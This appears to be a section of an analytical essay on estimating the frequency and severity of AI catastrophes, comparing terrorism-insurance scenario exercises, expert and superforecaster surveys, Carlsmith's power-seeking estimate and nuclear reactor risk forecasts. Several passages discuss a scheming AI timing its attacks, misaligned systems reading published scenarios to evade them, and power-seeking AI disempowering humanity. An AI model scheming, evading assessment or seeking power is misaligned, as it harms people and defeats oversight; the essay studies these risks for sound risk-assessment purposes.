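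Each year the Treasury collects data from insurers on their premiums and policies. It also asks most of them, excluding the small ones, to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, which changes every year. The purpose is to estimate how such an attack might affect the programme, according to a notice from the U.S. Treasury (2024).

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the 2024 question, which describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east across a quarter-circle of nearly 80 square kilometres. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and the medical costs of employees in the area.

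The scenario combines a fictional bomb with data on real buildings, employees and insurance policies, so an insurer can add up what it would owe without any record of similar attacks. The estimates can be far larger than past losses. Insurance Journal (2006) reports that the American Academy of Actuaries used scenarios to estimate insured losses of up to $778 billion from an attack on New York with chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological weapons. That is about 17 times the insured cost of 9/11.

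The exercise also avoids some of the problems of incident databases because answering is compulsory. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that, among larger domestic insurers, those that responded in 2024 accounted for at least 99% of relevant premiums.

But the Atlanta question leaves out the bomb's probability, so it produces one severity with no frequency, which isn't enough to price a policy or estimate a tail. It also measures what insurers would owe, which can be much less than the harm, since many commercial property policies exclude nuclear contamination. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives an idea of how large that gap could be. It warns that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. The paper suggests adding AI catastrophes to the Treasury's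 scenarios.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want to make the Atlanta exercise a routine way to assess advanced AI, and to add the probabilities it lacked. They sort catastrophes into events that people have observed, events that people have only imagined, and events that nobody has imagined yet. Records cover only the first kind. Writing scenarios moves events from the third kind to the second, so analysts can estimate their probability and cost.

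In one procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to a group of underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for real events, publishes the result, and starts again with a new story. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for a poison that is cheap to make and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the subway shuts down.

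Their mathematical model has losses arriving as sudden jumps at random times. If jumps of some kind arrive at a rate of λ per year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss per year is

λ × ξ.

This is the N × P × h formula for AI misuse again, with λ replacing the number of attempts times their chance of success. For real events, λ is the number of events divided by the number of years, and ξ is their average cost. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both values.

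Suppose the underwriters estimate that a poison attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, which adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios might have, say, a 25% chance of thinking of the attack. On average, her estimate would include $50 million of that yearly loss, and Carpenter and colleagues call the missing $150 million her bias.

The word "bias" is misleading here because it means a difference from the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If such an attack would happen once in 20,000 years, the correct figure is $2 million, and the analyst who usually forgets about the attack is closer than the underwriters who studied it. The model allows for errors in the estimated cost but assumes they average to zero.

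Carpenter and colleagues keep the people who write the stories separate from the people who estimate the probabilities, partly because they worry about exaggerated fears. Someone who has just written a vivid account of the end of the world may find it hard to call it unlikely, while an underwriter who didn't write it can be more sceptical.

This procedure seems sensible, but the formal argument for it assumes that underwriters make smaller errors about frequency when the imagined calamity is larger. The opposite is at least as plausible, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest events. If they distrust a scenario more just because its death toll is higher, the estimated severity distribution will slope downwards at the top whether or not the real one does. The procedure would then remove any second peak due to misalignment without testing whether it exists.

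The model also assumes that jumps occur independently of earlier ones. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this may suit a scheming AI system, which would avoid behaving predictably. But a system that waits for a good chance of success becomes more likely to act as it grows more capable or as security gets worse, so its rate of attack wouldn't be constant. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks tend to come in clusters, for example after hackers discover a new weakness.

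Another difficulty is that a strategic opponent could read the published scenarios and do something else. Carpenter and colleagues raise this possibility for misaligned systems and conclude that some scenarios should stay secret. They note that malicious people might learn from the scenarios too, so the objection applies to both misuse and misalignment. Brown and Cox similarly argue that a ranking of likely terrorist attacks can change which attack happens.

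### Whether the model allows a heavy tail

Carpenter and colleagues say that their framework can handle distributions with extreme losses. Their assumptions, read strictly, rule out heavy tails altogether.

The proofs rely on the *moment-generating function* of the losses, which is the average of e^(sZ), where Z is the size of a loss and s is any number. Its slope at s = 0 is the average loss, and its higher derivatives there give the averages of Z², Z³ and so on. It can give all these averages only if it is finite for values of s slightly above zero. That happens only if large losses become rare at least as fast as under some exponential distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rare more slowly, so the assumption excludes the lognormal and the stretched exponential as well as the power law.

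Some of the results hold under weaker assumptions. The formula for expected loss requires only a finite average, which a power law has if α is above 2. The formula for the variance requires α above 3. Deaths from terrorism, with an α of about 2.4, meet only the first condition, and data breaches, with an α of 1.7, meet neither.

Carpenter and colleagues could reply that no real harm is infinite, so every average is finite in practice. The proofs would then hold, but the estimates would still depend heavily on the assumed cap on harm. For terrorist attacks that kill at least 10 people, with an α of 2.4 and a cap of 8 billion deaths, the standard deviation is about 8,500 deaths. Lowering the cap to 800 million halves it, although no attack has come near either cap.

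A distribution with two peaks, such as one where 99% of failures do almost no harm and 1% kill everyone, has finite averages that are easy to calculate. The model therefore suits the usual picture of misalignment better than the usual picture of misuse, even though the method comes from terrorism insurance.

The procedure doesn't depend on these proofs, however. Instead of an average, underwriters could estimate the chances that losses exceed $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, which would give the conditional exceedance directly. Suppose they put those chances at 10%, 1% and 0.1% a year. Losses would then become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in cost, as in a power law with α = 2. With so few scenarios, a single judgement about the worst one can determine the distribution's shape. If the underwriters changed only the last figure to 0.5%, half of all losses above $10 billion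 would also exceed $100 billion, and the distribution might have a second peak.

The shape is also an input in Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. His example is a company that replaces its warehouse machinery with AI-driven robots. Nobody has much data on the robots' failures, so he borrows the distribution of failures from ordinary machinery and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose ε and a number ξ that sets how heavy the tail is. (This ξ has nothing to do with the average loss in Carpenter and colleagues' model.)

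In the distribution he uses, the chance that an extreme failure costs more than t is

(1 + ξt)^(-1/ξ),

with t measured in units of a typical extreme failure. At t = 1,000 this is about 1 in 250,000 when ξ = 0.5 and 1 in 1,000 when ξ = 1. Years of records on ordinary breakdowns wouldn't show which value was right. Perrier proposes updating both numbers as real failures accumulate, which is reasonable for a warehouse but would come too late for a takeover.

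### What models of misuse and loss of control use as inputs

The hypothesis about method assumes that misuse researchers mostly fit curves to historical data. That is true of research on terrorism and data breaches, but much less true of models of AI misuse.

The most detailed of these comes from SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, where Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. It then estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. These estimates depend on the AI system's scores on standard tests of hacking skill. A simulation repeatedly draws values for all of these quantities and multiplies them together.

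In these models, the baseline without AI comes from history, but the part about AI rests on judgement, as does the theory of misalignment.

There is a comparable calculation for loss of control. Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI breaks the danger into six steps and gives a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems that can plan and act strategically are possible and affordable | 65% |
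| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities together gives about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The cyber models have the same structure, since an attack also has to get through a series of steps. The main difference is that Carlsmith has nothing to compare his starting point with, while Murray and colleagues can use real crimes.

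Carlsmith's fifth step is a conditional exceedance. He estimates a 40% chance that misaligned AI goes on to disempower everyone if it causes more than $1 trillion of damage. In the other 60% of cases, the harm stops somewhere in between. If total loss counts as $500 trillion, roughly the world's private wealth, a power law would need an α of about 1.15 to give the same 40%. That is a much heavier tail than any in the records, but still far from all-or-nothing. Carlsmith reasons about agents throughout, so his estimate, like Greenblatt's, counts against the idea that agent models always produce a loss distribution with two peaks.

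### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked the same people the same questions about different hazards. The participants were 89 *superforecasters*, who had very good records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in one of the hazards. They made forecasts alone and in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

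The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, and the experts on each hazard are specialists in that hazard. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough conditional exceedance, which is the chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, leads to extinction.

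| Hazard and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens, experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |

If the contrast between the two pictures came entirely from method, it should shrink when everyone answers questions of the same form. It disappears among the experts. The biologists thought an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity had a 1 in 3 chance of killing nearly everyone, higher than the AI experts' figure for AI. The contrast is very clear among the superforecasters, whose ratio for AI was 14 times their ratio for pathogens.

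On AI, the experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen at all. The experts thought one nearly six times as likely, but the groups' ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk are close, at 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. On engineered pathogens, they disagree mainly about how bad a catastrophe would get. The experts thought one about four times as likely, but their ratio is 27 times as high. Superforecasters may have given more weight to remote populations and natural resistance, which led Millett and Snyder-Beattie to doubt that a pandemic would kill everyone.

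Nuclear war has a low ratio in both groups, even though it results from deliberate choices by strategic agents. The number of weapons and the effect on later harvests limit the harm, whatever the leaders want.

All of the ratios are far from the 78% implied by Levin's forecast. The AI experts' 25% implies that three in four AI catastrophes would leave many people alive, though the survivors might still have lost control of their future, which the extinction question doesn't measure. The Metaculus crowd was much closer to Levin, but it was forecasting a 95% fall in population, which is a lower threshold than extinction.

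These ratios are crude, because the median forecaster for catastrophe may not be the median forecaster for extinction. Suppose three people give catastrophe 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction 0.9%, 0.1% and 10%. The medians are 10% and 0.9%, so the ratio of medians is 9%. But the individual ratios are 90%, 1% and 50%, with a median of 50%. A better survey would ask each person for the probability of extinction given a catastrophe.

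The AI category also mixes misuse with misalignment. If half of AI catastrophes were misuse, with the same ratio as engineered pathogens, the ratio for misalignment would have to be about 34% to give the superforecasters' overall 18%. The same calculation with the experts' figures gives 17%, half their ratio for pathogens. Separating misuse from misalignment would therefore strengthen the contrast for the superforecasters and reverse it for the experts. Engineered pathogens aren't a pure case of misuse either, since one could escape from a laboratory by accident.

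Forecasters can answer the same form of question about every hazard and still reason about each one differently. A forecaster who has read about power-seeking will probably use those arguments to estimate the risk from AI, and use the history of epidemics to estimate the risk from pathogens. The tournament removes differences in how researchers collected the estimates, but not differences in the literature behind them.

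The institute followed this up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 22 people with opposite views. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

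They agreed much more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The question combines several levels of harm, so the answers don't give a conditional exceedance. But they support the idea that the two groups disagree more about how soon AI could do great harm than about whether it could.

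Neither group has been reliable on the pace of AI. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. These errors are a reason to distrust the low forecasts of catastrophe more than the ratios, because a forecaster could be badly wrong about when dangerous systems will arrive and still be right about how their failures would unfold.

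### A test from nuclear power

Nuclear power is a rare case where people estimated the frequency of a new kind of disaster by different methods and later found out whose estimate was closer. Insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report, estimated about one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. It used event trees, the method that later caused the dispute about bioterrorism.

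With 70 reactors, roughly the number in the United States at the end of the 1970s, the insurers' rate implies an incident about every six years, and the government's implies one every 286 years. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. The government's figure implied at most about a 1.4% chance of a meltdown within four years of the report. A later review found that the insurers' rate was of the right order of magnitude.

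How accurate the insurers and the government were depends on what counts as a serious incident. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five of them had melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, so both estimates were off by a factor of about seven, with the insurers' too high and the government's too low. Less severe incidents were more common, so a broader definition brings the observed rate closer to the insurers' estimate.

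The case shows that a detailed engineering model can be less accurate than a cruder estimate by people with money at stake. But a single success could be luck, and the insurers had a reason to guess high because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, so the case doesn't show that insurers are generally good at such estimates. Reactors also have no goals, so they can't choose when to fail or adapt to a safety assessment, as a misaligned AI might.

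Both estimates concerned the frequency of accidents, not their severity, so the case provides little evidence about the shape of the severity distribution. Reactors also accumulated hundreds of years of combined operating experience within a decade or two, which was enough to expose a large error. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction this way. Getting the order of magnitude right also wouldn't settle the question about AI, because multiplying the superforecasters' ratio for engineered pathogens by ten would remove most of the difference between it and their ratio for AI.
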